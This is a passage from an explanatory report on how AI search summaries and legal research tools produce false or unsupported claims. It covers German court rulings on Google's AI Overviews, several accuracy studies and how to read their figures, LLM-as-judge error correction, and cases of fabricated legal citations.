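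Google handled chemtrail queries better, perhaps because the theory dates from the 1990s and Google demoted problematic results about it after researchers criticised the company in 2015. The newer theory has had less attention. For loaded queries, the ordinary results also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. The study covers one week and two topics, and it examined what Google displayed, so it can't show whether anyone believed it.

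Google replied that overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That fairly describes how the slant gets in, but it is a weaker defence of an answer written in full sentences than of a list of matching pages, because readers can more easily mistake a paragraph that agrees with their query for a finding.

The user may not have chosen the slanted word. In the Munich case, Google's search box suggested "scam" after the publisher's name, and anyone who clicked the suggestion out of curiosity received an overview confirming it.

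### Why few people notice

People usually search for things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting wrong answers. Punwasi noticed the error about Hogan only because he had just read the news. If he had asked out of idle curiosity, he would probably have believed that Hogan was alive.

Users can't identify a false sentence by its wording, because a model writes false sentences as fluently as true ones. Google puts the same warning under every overview, saying that AI can make mistakes and that users should double-check, so the warning doesn't identify which answers to check. Checking links is slow, and users still need to read the page even when the site is reputable. Some readers may not know that they need to check. Xu and colleagues point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas overviews appear in ordinary search results, and many users may not realise that a machine wrote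 them.

An error often harms someone other than the person who reads it. The doctor in the AI Mode case learned of his supposed conviction on 28 August 2026, when a colleague told him. He could not know how many patients or employers had seen the claim before then.

Errors are also hard to report because the tool writes a new answer each time. Two people who type the same query seconds apart can get different answers, one true and one false. If a user complains, the company may be unable to reproduce the answer, leaving a screenshot as the only record.

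### Fewer clicks, and what they show about belief

Readers who open the linked pages may catch an error, but AI Overviews make them less likely to open those pages. In a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, cited by Xu and colleagues, the overviews cut clicks on organic (unpaid) results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users didn't report being more satisfied.

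In a field experiment, people search as they normally would, and chance determines who gets the overviews. This is much better than comparing searches that happen to have an overview with searches that don't, because Google is much more likely to show an overview for a question than for another kind of query, and a question with a short answer might attract few clicks anyway. Random assignment rules out that explanation, so the overviews themselves very probably caused the fall in clicks.

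The experiment measured users' behaviour and satisfaction, but not what they believed. A skipped click counts towards the 38% whether the user got the correct time of the last ferry or accepted a wrong one. A click doesn't prove that the user checked anything, either. The satisfaction result is just as hard to interpret, because users who don't know that an answer misled them have no reason to rate it lower.

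Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, whose work Xu and colleagues also cite, estimated that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Their study was quasi-experimental: they compared cases that differed in exposure but did not assign the exposure themselves. This requires more assumptions than a randomised trial, but the result is in the same direction.

Lost visits could eventually affect accuracy too. At least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry display advertising, which earns less when fewer people visit. A travel blog, The Planet D, closed after losing 90% of its traffic when overviews were introduced, though they may not have caused the whole loss. Small specialist sites are often the only honest pages on an obscure subject, and if they close, the tools will have fewer sources to summarise.

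In a separate controlled experiment, researchers showed people mock search pages, and exposure to AI summaries shifted their attitudes and their support for policies. The controlled design makes it reasonable to credit the summaries with the change. However, people who know they are in a study may read a summary more carefully than they would at home.

A change of attitude also doesn't show that someone has come to believe something false, because an accurate summary of good evidence should change some people's minds. And a person can remember a false date without changing their politics. To measure the harm from errors, researchers would have to show some people a correct overview and others a false one, let both groups click freely, and later ask them about the fact. Neither experiment's reported results measure that harm.

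### When a court treats the summary as Google's own words

Courts can hold professionals responsible for AI errors they pass on, but the Munich publishers wanted an order against the company whose tool had written the text. German courts can order a *Störer*, or "interferer", to stop a harm even if it wasn't at fault. A direct interferer caused the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect one contributed to a harm someone else caused. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, so Google has to act on a link only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

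The publisher and a related company emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Google asked for more information on 24 February.

On 28 May, LG München I ruled that Google was a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own statement. The tool had put the results into its own words, arranged them under headings that no source used and answered "Yes". Above all, it had made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, including the connection with the other companies. The court held Google responsible for the result because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.

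Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts already hold publishers liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

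The judges also saw no reason to extend search engines' legal protection to Google's overviews. They reasoned that people need search results to use the web, but not a summary on top of them. A search engine can't easily check whether other people's pages are true, whereas Google can compare its overview with the pages behind it. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue, because the linked sites had never made the claims.

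The order covers most but not all of the statements. The publishers hadn't shown that it was false to describe them as working with a certain debt collector, and one other claim they objected to wasn't in the overview. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case was for an interim injunction, so the court awarded no damages. By the time of the ruling, new overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still granted the injunction because Google had given no binding promise and couldn't rule out that the old claims would return.

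The judges didn't need to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had complained. They also held Google responsible for some claims that may have come from customer reviews, since the overview had reworded them and Google couldn't show that they were true. On that reasoning, a company could be liable for a summary that accurately repeats a false page, even if an attacker planted the page.

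Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final when Connor reported it in June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). That argument is weak here because the most damaging claim wasn't on any of the linked pages.

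### A Berlin court sees a search result

Four days after the Munich ruling, another regional court, LG Berlin II (2026), took a very different view of the same feature. A perfume company had objected to AI Overviews and AI Mode answers that named cheap imitations of its perfumes and linked to the sellers.

| | Munich, 28 May 2026 | Berlin, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Did Google damage the publishers' reputation? | Did Google use the trade marks in its own commercial communication? |
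| What an ordinary user sees | A complete answer with no sign that it may be unreliable | A new format for search results, containing other sites' material |
| Who controls the content | Google, through the AI and its algorithms | Mainly the websites, because Google doesn't steer the result |
| Outcome | Injunction against most of the claims | Application refused |

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings needn't contradict each other. The perfume text largely matched the search results below it, while the Munich text added accusations and advice. Trade mark law is also narrower, since a company can mention a brand without using it to sell anything. The perfume company had made clear that it wasn't suing over a failure to act after a complaint.

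That explains the different outcomes, but the two courts still disagree about what an ordinary user thinks. The Berlin judges believed that users don't expect Google to create its own content, even if the text didn't expressly refer to its sources. Neither judgment cites a survey of users about this. The Berlin view is also hard to apply to an error like the one in Munich, because a user may well understand that an overview summarises other people's pages and therefore assume that at least one of those pages contains the accusation.

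The doctor also won an injunction later in the year. He had written to Google on the day his colleague alerted him, but Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's warning letter on 15 September also failed. Pfitzer reports that the regional court in Aachen then held urgent proceedings and barred the false AI Mode answers. Like the publishers, the doctor had complained first, so his case does not show what Google owes people who have not yet discovered an error.

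*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) places the Munich ruling in a wider trend. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that competition law could make a company liable for an AI overview. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno calls this convergence, though he doesn't discuss the Berlin decision. The Hamm appeal could bring a more authoritative answer, but it concerns unfair competition law and might leave the question of reputation open.

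### The United States and Canada

Defamation cases are harder to win in the US, where the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant was at least negligent, whereas the Munich injunction didn't depend on fault. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely described him to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The Munich judges, by contrast, had rejected Google's argument that users already know to be careful with AI.

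The Georgia case involved a chatbot and a sceptical reader, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a search summary that thousands of people read and believed. DLA Piper (2026) notes that plaintiffs have brought other defamation claims against AI companies, although most of the suits it discusses are product liability claims over alleged harm to mental health.

Companies have also tried to treat the AI as a separate party. When Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a customer, it argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the case to argue that companies should be responsible for AI summaries as newspapers are for articles, because both involve rewriting other people's words and choosing what to include. The Air Canada case is only partly comparable,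 since the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while Google's overviews mostly describe third parties.

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else's carelessness. A company sued over a false summary could therefore argue that it couldn't have foreseen that particular error, at least until someone reported it.

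## Measuring whether summaries are accurate and supported

The errors about Hulk Hogan and the Munich publisher show that AI search tools get things wrong, but not how often. To estimate a rate, researchers check many answers by the same rules. They have three main ways of doing this, and each counts something different, which is why published failure rates run from under 10% to nearly 50%.

### Three ways to check an answer

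Suppose someone asks when the last Norholm ferry leaves. The tool replies, "The last boat leaves at 19:30, and bicycles travel free", and links to the ferry company's timetable. The timetable gives the time but doesn't mention bicycles.

One method is to ask the tool questions with known answers. The tester writes down the correct answer (19:30) in advance and marks the reply right if it gives that time. This measures accuracy directly, but only for the fact in the question. The claim about bicycles could be false and the link useless without affecting the score. The method also needs questions with one short, settled answer, so it can't cover much of what people ask about health or politics.

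Another method uses software to split a reply into individual claims and check each one against the cited page. Suppose a reply says that a boat leaves at 19:30 and that bicycles travel free, and cites the timetable. If the timetable supports only the departure time, half of the claims are supported. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, so the method works on almost any query. But it measures only support, so a claim copied from an outdated or planted page passes. It also misses omissions. If the reply doesn't mention that the boat doesn't run on Sundays, a traveller could be stranded even though every claim matches the timetable.

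Testers can also ask expert readers to rate the whole answer. Someone who knows the ferry would notice the missing Sunday exception, a misleading tone or a badly chosen source. Expert review is slow and expensive, so these studies use few questions. Two experts may also disagree about how serious an omission is.

### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi combined the first two methods. It took its questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 short factual questions that OpenAI built to test language models. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, describes the procedure:

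1. Software typed each question into Google, expanded the AI Overview and converted a screenshot of it to text.
2. It followed the overview's links, most of which point to a particular fragment of a page, and copied those fragments.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer.
4. HallOumi++, Oumi's own claim-checking model, looked for each of the overview's claims in the copied fragments.

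Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. According to The Star, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures give the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported:

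$$0.85\times(1-0.37)\approx 0.54\qquad\qquad 0.91\times(1-0.56)\approx 0.40$$

A user in February was more likely to get the right answer than a user in October, but less likely to get one that the links fully supported.

Oumi describes the figures differently in its own charts. In Webb's account, 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, not only the correct ones, and they come from the 158 questions for which both rounds produced a usable overview and usable citations. On those questions, the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. That is close to the result above, but the sample is small. If the two rounds are treated as separate samples, the real fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 25 points. The February estimate is more reliable because Oumi could check 1,609 questions from that round, and 39% of those answers were correct and fully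 supported.

Under this strict standard, an answer failed if it contained even one unsupported claim, including a claim unrelated to the question. Of the 4,876 individual claims in the February sample, 67% were supported. HallOumi++ checked claims only against the fragments Google had linked to, so it would count a claim as unsupported even if the support appeared two paragraphs further down the same page. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use more of a page than the linked fragment, or use pages that Google doesn't list.

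The overview that gave the wrong year for the Bob Marley museum came from this test, and it shows why Oumi needed both methods. Comparing the overview with SimpleQA's answer was enough to mark it wrong, but checking whether the linked pages supported it could easily have passed it, because one of those pages gave both the right year and the wrong one.

### Google's objections

Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, argued that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version of the test, which has fact-checked answers to about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores differ by no more than about 3 points between the two versions. That limits how much bad reference answers could have distorted the result, but 3 points would still be a third of the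 9% error rate.

The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had already failed, so it is harder than a typical set of searches. It was also designed for models without web access. AI Overviews may well be right more than 91% of the time on ordinary queries. But neither objection does much to explain the unsupported claims. Whether a linked passage supports a sentence doesn't depend on SimpleQA's answers, although obscure questions may have fewer good pages to link to.

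The New York Times article also reported Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. This assumes that every search produces an overview. In Xu and colleagues' study, 13.7% of queries did, which would reduce the figure to about 7 million an hour. That is probably still too high, because the error rate comes from questions that are harder than everyday searches.

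The Decoder points out that Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results. Web pages also contain errors, and a user who skims three of them can get a year wrong.

### Checking 98,020 claims against their links

Xu and colleagues avoided some of the problem with SimpleQA by using queries trending on Google. Their 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews. A language model extracted the atomic claims from these overviews, compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages, not only the linked fragments, and gave it one of five labels.

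| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting statements about the claim | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A statement that contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |

The ambiguous and incorrect claims make up the 4.1% that conflicted with a cited page. According to one overview, the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

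The 7.0% needs more care because it covers claims that were absent from the text the researchers could retrieve. They didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which often block automated visitors and accounted for about 14% of the overviews' links. If those pages supported every contradicted or omitted claim in the overviews that linked to them, the share of unsupported claims would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the missing pages probably explain only some of the unsupported claims.

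Changing web pages also cause measurement errors, including in the conflicts. An overview may give the correct temperature at noon, but the claim will no longer match the weather page if researchers collect the page that evening. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mostly for this reason. Missed claims can bias the result in the other direction. When two people reviewed 100 overviews, they found 273 facts that the software had failed to extract, compared with 1,379 claims that it had extracted. Nobody checked whether the missed facts were supported.

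The sample was also limited, with just over half of the queries about sport and all of them from one US location. The queries were about trending topics, which tend to have plenty of recent coverage, so the results could be quite different for the obscure subjects that planted pages dominate most easily.

### Why better sources didn't mean better-supported claims

Xu and colleagues found that a site's credibility had little to do with support for the claims. This is plausible because the credibility score describes a whole website, while support depends on one sentence and one page. A model can add a detail from its training that isn't on the cited page as easily when it cites Reuters as when it cites a blog.

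Topic seems to matter more. The share of claims that were supported was highest for health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%), and the researchers suggest that support depends on how much authoritative text exists on a subject. After they removed queries about live information, such as school closures, between 85.9% and 94.8% of claims were supported in 18 of the 19 categories.

Google therefore can't fix unsupported claims just by choosing better sites. Good sources still matter for accuracy, and Oumi found slight evidence of this, as overviews cited Facebook 7% of the time when they were wrong and 5% when they were right.

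The credibility scores are uncertain. The cited sites also scored higher than the ordinary results on two other sets of credibility ratings, but those ratings share some data with the main score. A more independent measure, based on links between news sites, showed no clear difference.

### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The largest study to use expert readers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers didn't select them for difficulty. Some broadcasters added local questions.

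271 journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem, for example, was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, including misquotation. Counting lesser issues, 81% had at least one problem.

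One assistant raised the average considerably. The last column below, calculated from the study's published counts, covers factual accuracy without misquotation.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would have been about 34%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors, although it made more minor ones than the others. Its main weakness was sourcing, a category that includes giving no links, and a test that measured only accuracy would not have detected it.

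Results also varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The second question calls for judgement about a changing story, which leaves more room for errors and for disagreement between raters.

Broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI companies use their journalism and compete for their audience. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one product, but they could still have been too strict with AI in general. Project teams rechecked every rating of "significant", which would remove some false alarms but wouldn't reveal problems that a journalist had overlooked. The prompts may also have raised the number of sourcing errors, because each one included a request to use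 the broadcaster's own material where possible. This gave the assistant an extra chance to credit that broadcaster with something it hadn't reported.

### Has the 45% figure changed since?

The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) mentioned hopes of repeating the larger study on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in its campaign for AI regulation. The 45% therefore describes products from mid-2025, and OpenAI had already replaced the version of ChatGPT in the study by the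 time the results appeared.

In August 2026, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ran a newer test with much harder questions. They put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly rejected the false claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). These results are encouraging about how chatbots handle loaded questions, but they don't show how often chatbots' ordinary news answers are well sourced, so they can't be used to update the 45% figure.

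### Why 9%, 11% and 45% don't contradict one another

| Study | What it counts | Questions | Products | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi | Answers that get the requested fact wrong | Hard trivia | AI Overviews, February 2026 | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims that the cited pages don't support | Trending searches | AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | 11% |
| EBU and BBC | Answers with at least one significant issue of any kind | News | Four free chatbots, May and June 2025 | 45% |

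Measuring the same data by answer instead of by claim gives a much higher error rate. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, because an overview had about 13 claims on average. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would have contained one. The real figure is lower because such claims cluster in the worst answers.

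This also helps to reconcile Oumi's results with those of Xu and colleagues. Oumi found 33% of claims unsupported, three times the share Xu and colleagues found, but it checked only the linked fragments and used harder questions. The results look much closer for whole answers. Oumi found that 39% of overviews were correct and fully supported, and Xu and colleagues found that 42% were fully supported.

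The EBU figure closest to Oumi's 9% is the 20% for major accuracy problems. The EBU's journalists judged everything in an answer, while Oumi's accuracy test covered only the requested fact. The EBU study also used older chatbots, and many of its news stories were more complicated than a date or a name. The 9% is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a date, while the rates for whole answers matter more to someone who plans to copy a whole paragraph into a report.

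### When a model does the checking

Oumi and Xu and colleagues used language models as judges because checking thousands of answers by hand would take too long. A judge can miss a wrong answer or flag a right one. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If $p$ is the true share of wrong answers, the share that the judge flags, $q$, is

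$$q=\text{sensitivity}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge catches, and the second counts right answers that it flags by mistake. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it when language models grade other models.

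Suppose a judge flags 9% of answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Then

$$p=\frac{0.09+0.97-1}{0.90+0.97-1}=\frac{0.06}{0.87}\approx 0.069$$

The true error rate is about 7%. Out of 1,000 answers, 69 are wrong, and the judge flags 62 of them. It also flags 28 of the 931 correct answers, so nearly a third of the 90 answers it flags are actually correct.

These error rates for the judge are invented, but they show how much specificity matters when most answers are right. With the same 9% flagged and the same sensitivity, the true error rate would be 9.0% if specificity were 99%, and 4.7% if it were 95%. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 23% and understates it when the true rate is higher.

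To use the correction, researchers need people to label some answers so that they can measure the judge's mistakes. If they estimated the specificity and sensitivity above from 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the 95% range for the true rate would be roughly 3% to 11%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so they should label many more right answers than wrong ones. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling, researchers would label more than five right answers for each wrong one in this example.

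Oumi's published check of HallOumi++ covered only 25 overviews. Webb reports no false positives and about 3% false negatives. These results are reassuring, but they are too little evidence to estimate the error rate precisely.

Xu and colleagues had people review 100 of their judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. The reviewers agreed with all 60 verdicts that a claim was ambiguous, incorrect or omitted, but found the judge too generous in 2 of the 40 verdicts that a claim was clear or vague. If both of those claims were really unsupported, and the sample is typical, the true share of unsupported claims would be

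$$0.110+0.05\times 0.890\approx 0.155$$

or about 15%, not 11%. If the reviewers had only moved the "clear" one down to "vague", the estimate would barely change. Either way, in this study the judge's mistakes probably hid some failures, which is the opposite of what happened in the invented example.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the rest, though it still works if the share of wrong answers differs between the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that using one set of labels for several models requires the judge to make mistakes in the same way on each. In a comparison like Oumi's, if Gemini 3 phrases its answers in a way that makes them harder for HallOumi++ to match to a source, part of the apparent fall in support would come from the judge.

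The same paper warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge is weak. As sensitivity and specificity approach the level of guessing, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero, and small errors in the top change the result greatly. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found that using the available human labels directly would give a more precise estimate than using them to correct any of the judges. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better.

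### Answers that change between runs

All of these studies have to deal with tools that can answer the same question differently each time. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on different days. In 96% of pairs, Google showed an overview in both searches or in neither. But when both searches showed one, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of pairs and the set of links in 0.24%. On average, only about 16% of the links that appeared in either overview appeared in both.

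Some of this variation is harmless, because news changes from day to day and two differently worded answers can both be right. The overall share of supported claims also seems much steadier than the individual answers. It moved only from 89.0% to 89.1% when the researchers counted each distinct query once, however often it was repeated.

Testers can only tell whether a tool fails on the same questions every time or fails at random by repeating each question. An accuracy of 91% in a single run could mean that the tool always gets the same 91% of questions right and always fails on the rest. It could also mean that the tool has a 91% chance of getting any question right each time. In the second case, someone who asked the same question five times would get five right answers only 62% of the time, because $0.91^5\approx 0.62$. Asking again would be a useful check only in that case.

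For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand, with consistency as one of five criteria. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some gave old information as current, and several applied a rule from one part of the UK to the whole country. The study has far fewer questions than SimpleQA, which has 4,000, but asking them repeatedly can catch errors that come and go, which a single run of SimpleQA can't.

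### Summaries of supplied documents

In a test on live search, an unsupported claim may come from poor retrieval or poor writing. To study the writing alone, testers give the model a document, ask for a summary and check each claim against that document. They know exactly what the model read, which Oumi couldn't know about Google's overviews. This method is also closer to how a law firm or a consultant uses a summarisation tool on its own files.

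A summary can score high on such a faithfulness test without being useful. A model could copy the first sentence of a contract and get full marks, even if the client had asked about the termination clause. A good test therefore also has to check whether the summary does what the user asked and keeps the exceptions that matter.

Google maintains the FACTS Leaderboard, a public benchmark of factual accuracy that includes tests using web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* notes that Google keeps some questions private, so that developers can't train their models on them, and accepts models from other companies. But Google is ranking its own products against its competitors', and Hacks/Hackers recommends caution about the exact order until outsiders have repeated the tests.

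The closest recent equivalent for a widely used product is Xu and colleagues' study from spring 2026, in which the cited pages supported 89.0% of claims in Google's overviews and directly contradicted 2.7%. Google's model may have read pages that the overviews didn't cite, so these figures don't purely measure faithfulness. The results may still be better than those of earlier tools. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which the sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of statements, though that study used different questions and standards.

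Reports of falling "hallucination" rates are hard to apply to summaries because testers define the word differently. Oumi uses it for a claim that the model's sources don't support, while other tests use it for a wrong answer from memory, with no document involved. The Decoder reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate on an index of general ability was 38 points lower than Gemini 3's. Such an improvement may make a model less likely to invent an answer, but Oumi's results for Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 are a reason not to assume that the model's links will support more of what it writes.

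## How false legal citations arise and how common they are

Lawyers have to cite earlier decisions or statutes for the legal claims they make in court. An American case citation follows a fixed form, as in "Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., 995 F.2d 348 (2d Cir. 1993)". It names the parties, gives the volume, series and page where the decision is printed, and ends with the court and year. A judge or opponent can look the case up, and if the citation is false, the court may write about it in a public decision. Court filings are therefore one of the few places where errors in AI answers leave a record.

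### How a tool produces a false citation

A model without retrieval cannot look cases up. Because real citations follow the same pattern, it can produce names and numbers that fit the pattern but belong to no case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which made the problem famous in 2023, two New York lawyers had filed a brief citing several decisions invented by ChatGPT. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings* exists, but it came from a different court and is unrelated to the invented one.

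In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether newer models produce fewer false citations. They gave eight ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases. The rate was about 25% for the GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024, but it rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the 1.23% rate and a 74% chance at the 6.57% rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

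A tool with retrieval may find nothing that answers the question and write an answer anyway. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case by another judge, probably because the text contained the plaintiff's name, William Luther, and the word "judge" nine times. General search tools can also lead to false citations. In 2026, an English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently from an AI response to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*.

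The tool can also find a relevant case but misstate it. A court's opinion describes both sides' arguments, the ruling under appeal and many earlier cases, so the tool can easily attribute one person's words to another. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's AI tool credited a court with recognising the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, when the court had only described what the defendant announced. A lawyer named Guyer traced a false quotation in his filing to a similar mix-up. Above the Law, a legal news site, reports that the AI took the word "mockery" from other cases quoted in the Supreme Court's *Bostock* opinion and attributed it to *Bostock* itself.

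Some of Westlaw's answers repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's system had flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to keep bad cases out of the answer removed the citation that a lawyer needed to spot the error.

### Invented cases, false quotations and misstated rulings

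A fabricated citation refers to a source that doesn't exist. False quotations and misstated rulings both misrepresent a real source. Liu and colleagues collected examples from US court records:

| Kind of error | Example | Where it was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist | Court order, *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* |
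| Name and number from different cases | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Court opinion, *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* |
| False quotation | A plaintiff quoted words that don't appear in the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* | Opponent's filing, *Harris v. Take-Two* |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation claims that it doesn't contain | Opponent's filing, *Jakes v. Youngblood* |

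Courts have described the last two kinds as well. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, discussed a fake quotation from a real case in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta* (2026). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, which a Delaware court decided in November 2026. A lawyer in that case had removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. This turned the false quotations into misrepresented holdings, which are harder to spot because there are no exact words to search for.

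An Arizona brief in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security* contained every kind of false citation: three fabricated cases, five false quotations and six misrepresented cases. Fabricated citations are the most common kind in court decisions, according to Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), but they are also the easiest for a court to notice. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026).

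### Testing tools sold to lawyers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both promoted retrieval as the solution to invented cases. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

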